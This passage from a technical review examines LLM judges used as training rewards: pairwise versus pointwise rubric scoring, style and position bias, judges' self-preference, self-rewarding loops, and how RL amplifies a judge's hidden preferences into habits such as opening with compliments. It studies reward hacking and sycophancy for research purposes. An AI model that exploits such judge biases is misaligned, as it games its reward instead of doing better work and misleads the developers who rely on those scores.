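| Pointwise scoring | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |

The full system beats pointwise scoring by 3.3 points on average. But when the judge wrote its criteria without seeing the answers, it did about as well as pointwise scoring, with 86.2 against 86.1 on RewardBench v2 and 75.5 against 76.2 on the Chinese preferences. So most of the gain seems to come from writing criteria to fit the two answers, and little from comparing them.

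The wording of the meta-rubric matters at least as much as the switch to pairwise comparison. The researchers refined their first draft with an automated search that tried edits and kept those that produced the best agreement with about 2,000 human preferences. This added 5.3 points on RewardBench v2, compared with 4.6 for changing from pointwise to pairwise judging. A pairwise judge using the first draft scored slightly lower than a pointwise judge using the refined version.

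The gains are also smallest where style bias should matter most. Comparison adds 1.9 points on RM-Bench, which includes pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer, and 0.7 on JudgeBench, which tests judges on hard reasoning under common biases. It adds 6.1 on the Chinese part of PPE, which consists of votes by users of a public chat arena. Those users may like some of the same styles as the judge, so agreement with them isn't evidence that the judge ignores style. Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B), a scalar reward model that scores each answer alone, reaches 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 93.0 for the full system, so a judge evidently doesn't need to compare answers to do well on this test.

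All four benchmarks also use fixed answers that weren't written to score well with the judge being tested, so agreement with their labels doesn't show how accurate the judge would remain if answers were optimised against it.

### The training comparison

Jia and colleagues tested the method as a reward by training the same starting policy three times on the same data, changing only the source of the reward.

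| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (skill at judging) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Simple QA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

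This is a better test than the ablations because the policy could exploit each reward. The pairwise version has the highest average, but about half of its lead over the pointwise version and nearly three quarters of its lead over the scalar model come from JudgeMark-v2. Without that benchmark, the averages are 74.6 for the scalar model, 74.4 for the pointwise rubric and 75.6 for the pairwise one. On EQ-Bench, the test closest to giving advice, the pairwise version scores lowest of the three, though only by a point. The table gives no margins of error, and the policy is an in-house 235-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

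None of the five benchmarks measures whether the policy learned the judge's preferences. Jia and colleagues observe that the policy trained on comparisons takes clearer stances and expresses more emotion than the one trained on the scalar model, and suggest this may be a new ability emerging from training. But the criteria in their meta-rubric include encouragement, vivid metaphors and "golden sentences", so the policy may simply have learned to supply them. We also can't tell from their printed examples whether readers like the result.

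### When an added style reverses the verdict

The case against pairwise comparison rests on experiments that deliberately add style to answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two small and two large open models as judges. They took existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and mistakes. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

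In a separate test, one answer in each pair had the added style, but a program confirmed that both followed every formatting instruction. The prompt limited the judges to comparing formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips when grading 1–7 | Flips when comparing | Ties when grading | Ties when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
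| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and grades in about 9%. Some of these changes may have been correct because the rewriting improved the answers. That can't easily explain the difference between the two rates, though, because both methods were given the same rewritten answers. Answer order can't explain it either, since the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

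Part of the difference may come from the coarse grading scale. When 85 to 93% of pairs receive identical grades, the grades have probably been rounded to whole numbers, and rounding hides any preference too small to move an answer from 5 to 6, along with small differences in quality. A developer who uses fractional grades as rewards may therefore see less of this robustness, especially with GRPO, which can turn a tiny gap into a large advantage.

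How much the answers differed in quality also mattered. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three of them, and made the worse answer more assertive. The comparing judges chose the worse answer much more often when it broke one or two instructions than when it broke all three. The grading judges' accuracy stayed about the same however many it broke.

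### Why a visible difference might count for more

The simple model of a judge's score as quality plus a style bonus doesn't predict these results. With a fixed bonus, an answer that gets the lower grade also loses the comparison. One can repair the model by letting the weight of style depend on the method:

lead of A over B = (difference in quality) + λ · (difference in style bonus),

where λ is 1 for separate grades and larger for comparisons. Suppose reply A is better by 0.20 and reply B has a style bonus of 0.15. Graded separately, A leads by 0.05. If comparing doubles the weight of style, A trails by 0.10.

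*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park et al., 2024) proposes a reason why λ might exceed 1. It compares the judge to an interviewer who favours the more fluent speaker of two engineers, although the other has stronger technical skills. Style is easy to see when candidates are side by side, while checking each one against the requirements takes more work. The paper cites psychological studies in which people facing complex choices also focus on a few easily visible features.

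In one of their cases, a user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists nine applications, from voice assistants to fraud detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two answers, but when it assessed the list alone, it flagged that the user had asked for a single example.

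Jeong and colleagues tested several judges on two sets of answer pairs. In the adversarial set, LLMBar, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. The ordinary set, from RewardBench, has typical chat answers. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human label, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Adversarial, graded | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, graded | Ordinary, compared |
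|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Every judge was more accurate on ordinary pairs when it compared the two answers, but more accurate on adversarial pairs when it graded each answer separately. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared adversarial pairs, it did worse than guessing, choosing the attractive but worse answer more often than the better one. GPT-4o's accuracy on adversarial pairs was only 1.9 points lower with comparison than with grading, a difference of six pairs out of 319, which could be chance.

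Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts in comparisons, and in 64 the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose. Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't help much, and it lowered accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 0.6 to 5.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These results give some reason to doubt that a judge becomes less biased just by writing more.

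Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge critique each answer in a separate call, then compare the two answers using both critiques. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judges wrote separate critiques of the same form but could see both answers, they reached only 37.6% and 68.7%. This difference is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the two versions differ mainly in whether the judge could see the other answer while writing each critique. On MT-Bench's ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about three points.

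Jeong and colleagues point out that developers can store the critiques and reuse them. For a group of 16 rollouts, one of which is the anchor, PREPAIR would need 16 critiques and 15 comparisons, about twice as many calls as plain comparison with the anchor. The Open Rubric System nearly reverses PREPAIR's order, since its judge begins with the differences between the answers.

### Position bias and judging in both orders

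Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, which can't affect a judge that sees one answer at a time. Suppose the judge rates answer A higher than answer B by d, before adding a bonus β for whichever answer comes first. A's lead is then d + β when A comes first and d − β when it comes second. If β is larger than d, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so swapping the answers reverses its choice. If d is larger than β, the judge picks A in either order. Position bias therefore matters most when the judge rates the answers about equally.

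If a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a position bias of β = 1, its verdicts on two equally good answers will contradict each other 61% of the time when their order is swapped. If one answer leads by 3, this falls to 13%. Without position bias, the figures would still be 50% and 9%, because verdicts on close pairs are partly chance. The rate of contradictions therefore doesn't measure position bias on its own, and one also has to know whether the contradictions mostly favour the same position.

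In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and favored the second position in 68 and the first in 38, so much of its inconsistency may be noise. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The newest judges seem much steadier. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of their five judges from 2026, although it did change those of all eight typed decision models.

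The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to call the pair a tie if the verdicts conflict. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and other researchers have since used it to produce training signals. The benefit depends on the judge. *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, found that correcting for order raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536 on one set of essays, where 1 is perfect agreement, but slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's, from 0.664 to 0.658.

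*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that cause most inconsistency often matter least for ranking models. A near-tie between two answers changes little on a leaderboard. But in training, the rollouts come from one policy and many pairs are close, so the same inconsistency affects much of the training signal.

On the four benchmarks, Jia and colleagues' judge rated between 6% and 20% of pairs as tied. During training, the share of ties began at about 30%, rose to 45% by step 70 and stayed there. They attribute the higher share in training to the similarity of rollouts from one policy. Comparing an anchor with 15 other rollouts in both orders takes 30 calls, and with 45% ties, only about eight of the 15 comparisons would yield a preference. Scoring already took 45% of each training step's time, more than generating the rollouts did.

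Jia and colleagues accept the loss because they consider ambiguous comparisons a source of reward hacking. The tie rule removes many verdicts that depend on chance or answer order, but it keeps those that depend on style. If two replies are equally good and the judge is biased toward headings, the one with headings wins in both orders, and the pair counts as a confident preference. As rollouts become similar in quality, style could account for a larger share of the remaining verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues' 35% figure also comes from judgments made in both orders.

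Averaging the two scores would waste less information. If A scores 1.2 in one order and −0.2 in the other, the average of 0.5 reflects that A's win was clearer than its loss. Averaging also cancels β exactly in the model above. A developer who can make only one call per pair can randomise the order, which turns position bias into noise.

The tie rule also complicates the benchmark results. On the Chinese preferences, the full system called 20.1% of pairs ties and still scored 82.3%. If every tie counted as an error, it could have scored at most 79.9%, so some ties must have earned credit or been excluded. Part of the lead over pointwise scoring could therefore depend on how the researchers treated ties under each method.

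### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which pairs each study tests. Pairwise comparison can be more accurate on average and still be easier to fool. In Jeong and colleagues' results, it raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 12.3 points on ordinary pairs and lowers it by 16.3 on adversarial ones, so it is more accurate overall if fewer than 43% of the pairs are adversarial. The limit is 29% for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4o. Jia and colleagues' benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary pairs, so it isn't surprising that comparison does better on them.

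However, the mix of pairs changes during training. The optimiser makes winning answers more frequent, including those that win by style, so pairs in which style and quality conflict may become more common. The answers in a pair also tend to be close in quality, and Tripathi and colleagues found that assertiveness did the most damage in such cases. For both reasons, the adversarial results are more relevant to training than their artificial construction suggests.

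Criteria explain some of the rest. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own criteria for each adversarial pair before comparing, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, slightly above its 52.4% from grading. Adding PREPAIR raised it to 58.3%. This fits the Open Rubric System's gains from better criteria. But Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to assess only formatting and ignore length, and naming the criterion in the prompt wasn't enough. Those judges gave a verdict directly, whereas Jia and colleagues' judge must score every criterion in writing, and a program computes the total. That may be the important difference, but none of these studies tested both procedures on the same pairs.

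In Jeong and colleagues' table, stronger judges lose less by comparing answers, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 2. But in Tripathi and colleagues' table, the 70-billion-parameter Llama flips more often than the 3-billion one, so size alone doesn't prevent flips. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Judges from 2026 tend to penalise padding and emotional tone, though Lukassen and colleagues measured this only in comparisons. If comparing gives visible style more weight, it may exaggerate these penalties just as it exaggerated the older judges' preferences. Having the same judges grade the same answers one at a time would show whether it does.

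The evidence supports using pairwise comparison with good criteria in training when the aim is to distinguish ordinary answers, but it does not support using it to remove style bias. Jia and colleagues could test whether it reduces style bias, because they trained one policy on pointwise scores and another on pairwise scores from the same starting model. Measuring the length of each policy's answers, counting the headings and compliments, and asking readers to choose between the answers blind would show which reward led the policy to rely more on style.

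## What happens when the judge and the writer are the same model

In self-critique training, one model writes both answers in a pair and then chooses between them. This can cause three different problems:

- **Self-preference.** The judge rates its own text above equally good text by other models.
- **Shared blind spots.** The judge misses an error because it would make the same error itself. If a model wrongly believes that employers can't withdraw a job offer, its answers may tell the woman that asking for more time carries no risk, and its critic will see nothing wrong with them.
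- **Joint drift.** Training updates the judge along with the writer, so a mistaken standard can develop together with the answers that satisfy it.

A judge can have one of these problems without the others. A judge from another company may miss the same errors as the writer because it was trained on similar data, and a judge that doesn't favor its own text can still miss its own mistakes.

### When every answer is the model's own

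Suppose a judge adds a bonus to any answer it wrote. When it compares two rollouts from the same policy, both get the bonus, so it cancels, as a judge's leniency does. The bonus can change the result when the judge compares a rollout with an anchor answer from another model. If four rollouts have qualities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the anchor has 0.55, two rollouts should win and two should lose. With a bonus of 0.2, all four win, and the policy learns nothing about which is better.

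A judge's preference for familiar text doesn't cancel out when the same model wrote all the answers, because some answers are more typical of the model than others. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on the validity of model judges, argues that these judges effectively equate quality with per-token likelihood, the probability they assign to each successive piece of text. For example, the model may often advise the woman to ask for two more weeks but rarely tell her that she seems to have made up her mind already.

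K2's objective shows what such a preference could do. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward includes φ times the logarithm of each answer's probability under the current policy. If the typical answer is ρ times as probable as the unusual one before an update, the objective moves this ratio towards

ρ^(1 + φ/τ).

With φ/τ = 0.2, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 2.3 times as probable after one round. This may do no harm on a mathematics problem, since the model's most frequent answer may well be the right one. In advice or fiction, it makes the answers more alike without making them better.

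The evidence for this preference is indirect. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference correlates with a judge's ability to recognise its own text and with the length of the text, but less with how predictable the judge finds it. They compared texts by different models, as do all the measurements of self-preference below, so none of them directly tests whether a model prefers its most typical rollouts. A direct test would record the probability of many rollouts from one policy, then have both the policy and an unrelated judge rank them. If the policy ranked its more probable answers higher than the unrelated judge did, and people didn't share that preference, familiarity would be the likely reason.

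### The first measurements

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also had human-written summaries. Each then compared its own summaries with the others, without being told who had written them. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

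They had no human ratings of these summaries, so for each pair of models they added together each model's confidence in its own summaries. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a confidence of 0.7, and both models applied the same standard, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3, giving a sum of 1. The sum exceeded 1 for every pair, which a difference in writing quality alone can't explain.

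Self-preference can also arise because models have different stylistic preferences. A model that favours brevity will write short summaries and prefer them, whether or not it recognises them as its own. Panickssery and colleagues therefore tested recognition separately. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and after fine-tuning on 500 articles, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

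The researchers do not regard the correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference. In a further test, they labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference to them on the other collection, or to Llama 2 on either.

### Telling bias from better answers

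A model that writes better answers than other models should often choose its own, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to check whether such choices were correct. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of the time those answers were better. The harmful cases, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer, persisted particularly on questions the judge had trouble answering.

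Even those cases may not be evidence of self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. They then calculated

excess = P(judge chooses its own bad answer) − P(judge chooses another model's bad answer),

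with the same better answer as the opponent both times. They reran four earlier studies in this way. The table shows some results from QuALITY, a reading test with known answers, and AlpacaEval, a set of general requests for which three other models decided which answer was better.

| Judge and test | Probability of choosing its own bad answer | Excess over other models' bad answers |
|---|---|---|
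| Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The correction reverses the ranking of the Qwen models by bias. Before it, the smallest model seems the most biased, but its judgments were close to random and it treated other models' bad answers the same way as its own. The largest made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers.

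About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this control. Roytburg and colleagues also report a figure of 89.6%. In their introduction, they describe it as the share of measured self-preference that uncertainty explains, but in their abstract they describe it as the share covered by the findings that remain significant. These can't both be right, so it's best not to use the figure.

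Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Self-preference bias was measured as the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose an arbitrary answer by a third model in both orders.

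A model judge doesn't necessarily favour its own text. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 0.7%, against 10.8%.

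Yang and colleagues claim that subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences for style, but this is doubtful. When third models wrote both answers in a pair, the choice of target is arbitrary, so a judge's preference for headings helps the target as often as it hurts it. The baseline therefore measures how consistent the judge is when the order of the answers changes. If LongCat favors headings and uses them more than other models do, that preference will still count as self-preference.

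In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score both their own captions and each other's. Even after adjusting for how strict each judge was, and then for how well each writer's captions scored with all the judges, they found that every model scored its own captions higher than the other judges did on average. The adjusted figures are in standard deviations, so they show the direction of the bias but not its size in points.

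### Self-preference under a rubric

A rubric narrows the judge's discretion, so one might expect it to remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a program can check. From IFEval, a test of following instructions, they took requirements such as "no commas", and from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench they took 5,685 unit tests. Twelve models judged whether each output met each criterion. The main measure is

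(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

The last figure may overstate the problem. GPT-5's verdicts on these unit tests were right 97% of the time, and when a judge rarely passes other models' failures, even a few mistakes about its own code can produce a high ratio. Its failures might also be harder to spot because it writes better code. To test this, the researchers grouped outputs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty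 may explain more of its result than of GPT-5's.

On IFEval, judges showed considerably stronger self-preference when they compared two outputs than when they applied a rubric or gave one overall score. This is a reason to be cautious about having a judge compare its own answers with other models' answers, but not about having it compare rollouts from one policy, where both answers are its own.

On HealthBench's medical conversations, where the criteria are less objective, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five large models. After a correction for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the vote did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. The two Llama models scored themselves more harshly than they scored others. Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication and emergency referrals,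 and on criteria that penalise an answer for containing something. It was comparatively weak on requirements that are easier to verify, such as following instructions.

More reasoning may not solve self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful choices. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this once they added their control, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when judges reasoned more. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

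### Telling a judge who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having each of ten models choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles for a story. The models wrote no stories, and the judges scored only the selections, from 1 to 7. The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

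Without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. But almost every other judge also ranked K2.6's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, a small self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. It also lost significance when they kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, although it then differed considerably from judge to judge.

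The researchers then told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of the truth. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own. Six judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the other label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label. With research proposals instead of story elements, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

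Developers can easily leave authorship labels out of a judge's prompt. If they tell the critic that it wrote both answers, the label's effect should largely cancel, as the judge's preference for its own text does. Labels are a problem when they attribute one answer to the model and the other to an outside reference, because they then favour one answer.

### Errors that the judge shares with the writer

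Some of what these studies count as self-preference may come from a model making the same mistake as writer and as judge. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes code for the wrong task. If it misreads the problem the same way when judging, it will predict that its code passes the tests. Another model's code may fail for a reason GPT-5 can detect. GPT-5's ratio would then be far above 1 even if it had no preference for its own code. Grouping outputs by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because the groups depend on the average of 12 judges and not on what is hard for GPT-5 in particular.

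Roytburg and colleagues' control has the same limit, since it matches answers by whether they are bad, not by what is wrong with them. To separate the two causes, a researcher could give the judge another model's answer containing the same mistake. If the judge accepted both answers equally often, the cause would be the mistake and not who wrote it. Koyama and colleagues report a case that could have either cause, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption describing something that wasn't in the image and scored it much higher than the other judges did.

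In self-critique training, self-preference cancels out between rollouts, but a blind spot shared by the writer and the critic does not. If every rollout contains the same error, no comparison penalises it. If only some do, the critic may prefer those rollouts because the error makes the answer sound more complete or more certain, and training will then make the error more common.

A rubric can help here if it contains information that the writer didn't have. A model that leaves out the father's care when it writes an answer can still check whether an answer mentions it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* relies on this difference between what the writer and the judge are given.

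### A frozen copy as the judge

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric for grading plans from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. The model being trained received only the goal. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B received both the goal and the rubric, and graded each plan. For each rubric item, it also checked the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether the plan was specific, well justified and efficient. The reward was the share of items that the plan met without violating any guideline, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required format.

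The copy's scores for the plans rose throughout training. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the reference judge, also rose at first, but began to diverge from the copy's after about 120 steps. By then the plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the copy's scores. They used the trained model from step 100 for their main results.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from that version with plans from the original model. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 research goals, which took 225 hours in total.

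| Question | Experts preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model 31 times and the original twice. This is good evidence that a model can improve by learning from its own grades, since the experts had no part in the training.

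The last two rows look like a shared blind spot. During training, the copy's grades for cost and effort improved while Claude's got worse, and the experts agreed with Claude. A model that misses needless complexity when judging probably also misses it when writing. But the experiment can't show that the blind spot came from using the same model as judge and writer, because the researchers didn't train a second policy with an equally strong judge from another family. That judge might have missed the same thing.

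Experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, suggest that the rubric mattered more than which model applied it. In Claude's evaluation, the original model satisfied 12.0% of rubric items. This rose to 21.7% after training with grades from a copy of itself and to 23.3% with grades from the 30B model, although the 30B run was twice as long. Without the penalty for moving away from the original policy, training with the 30B judge raised the score to 29.7% when the judge had goal-specific rubrics, but only to 20.9% when it had the general guidelines alone.

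No experts assessed plans from after step 120, so the later divergence is between two models' judgments. Claude is the stronger judge, but it isn't a perfect guide to what experts think. When Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on the same plans as the experts, their agreement with the experts was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A judge that changes with the writer

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the judge changes during training because it is the same model as the writer. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The updated model then repeats the process. The idea was that it would become a better judge as well as a better writer. Its answers also became longer from round to round. Meta-Rewarding, a successor from the same year, also has the model judge its own verdicts,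 so that training improves its judging directly, and includes a mechanism to limit answer length.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, examined whether the judging does improve. They reproduced the original loop with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The loop trains with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to a reference copy of the model. This gives the model a second, implicit reward besides its written verdicts:

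r(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Here β is a positive constant, π_θ the trained model and π_ref the reference copy. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable. If the model had learned one coherent standard, its verdicts and its implicit reward should usually favour the same answer. Instead, they disagreed on about half of the pairs:

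| Round | Disagreement on pairs used in the previous round | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two random verdicts would also disagree half the time. The left column is more worrying because the implicit reward has been trained on those pairs and should mostly reproduce the labels that the previous version of the model gave them. The current judge therefore seems to disagree with the previous version about as often as it agrees. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and be correcting old mistakes, or may never have become reliable, since nothing in the loop trains it to judge. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but steady improvement should have made the verdicts on new pairs more consistent over the rounds, and they became slightly less consistent.

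Zhou and colleagues' remedy penalises disagreement between the two signals and trains only on pairs where the signals agree. It raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14%. GPT-4 judged that benchmark, so the gain doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts. But agreement within one network is a weak check on its accuracy, because both signals can share an error. The team also had to correct separately for a preference for long answers, by subtracting an amount proportional to each answer's length.

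### Frozen or updated

A frozen critic's standard stays the same throughout training, so a rising score means that the policy has changed, and developers can compare scores from different stages. An updated critic's standard can change, which makes its scores harder to compare. The problem is worse when the critic compares a group's answers with each other, because the average win rate in a round robin is always one half. The average reward then stays the same whether the answers are getting better or worse.

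But a frozen critic can gradually become outdated as the policy changes. This could explain Goel and colleagues' result after step 120, since by then the frozen copy was grading plans unlike those it would have written itself. Alternatively, the copy may have had the weakness from the start, and the policy took 120 steps to exploit it. Updating the critic on the new plans would help in the first case, but in the second it would help only if the updates included evidence that unnecessary detail is bad. The copy's poor judgment of cost and effort seems to be an example of the second, because the experts found the plans too complex even at step 100.

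Updating the critic can also speed up drift. In the earlier example, the typical answer was twice as probable as an equally good but unusual one, and φ/τ was 0.2. If the critic is frozen, its preference multiplies that ratio by the same factor every round, and after ten rounds the typical answer is 2^3 = 8 times as probable. If the critic is the current policy, the typical answer becomes more familiar to it each round, and the ratio grows to 2^(1.2^10), or about 73. These figures assume that familiarity affects the reward exactly as in the formula, which nobody has measured. More generally, though, a shared update can strengthen the critic's own preference as well as pass it on to the writer.

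The evidence for each option comes from different models, tasks and methods. Goel and colleagues' experiment supports using a frozen critic for a limited number of steps, with detailed rubrics and an outside judge to decide when to stop. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that updating a critic only through the writer's training is risky, but it used a small model that had learned to judge from 2,000 examples. It doesn't test Moonshot's approach of updating K2's critic on tasks with known results, which gives the critic some evidence from outside the writer-critic loop. A fair comparison would train the same policy with a frozen critic, one that changes with the policy, and one that learns from verifiable tasks. People would judge the answers at regular intervals.

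## How training finds and amplifies a judge's hidden preference

A judge's preference for a feature affects training only if some rollouts have that feature. Those rollouts get slightly higher rewards, so the updated policy produces the feature a little more often, and the judge rewards it again. After enough rounds, most answers have the feature, even if they are no better than before.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

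Suppose 1% of a policy's replies open with a compliment, these replies are as good as the others, and the judge adds a small bonus b to each one's score. K2's objective multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward. If p is the share of replies with a compliment, every round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(b/τ). When this factor is 1.2, p reaches 6% after 10 rounds, 28% after 20, 71% after 30 and 94% after 40. The bonus per compliment stays constant, but its average over all replies is b·p, so the judge's average score follows the same S-shaped curve as p while quality stays flat.

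Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for a policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. With β = 1/τ as the strength of optimisation,

change in p = p(1 − p) · (m_1 − m_0) / Z.

Here m_1 is the average of exp(βr) over the original policy's answers with the feature, m_0 is the average over those without it, and Z is the average over all answers. When β is small, this is approximately

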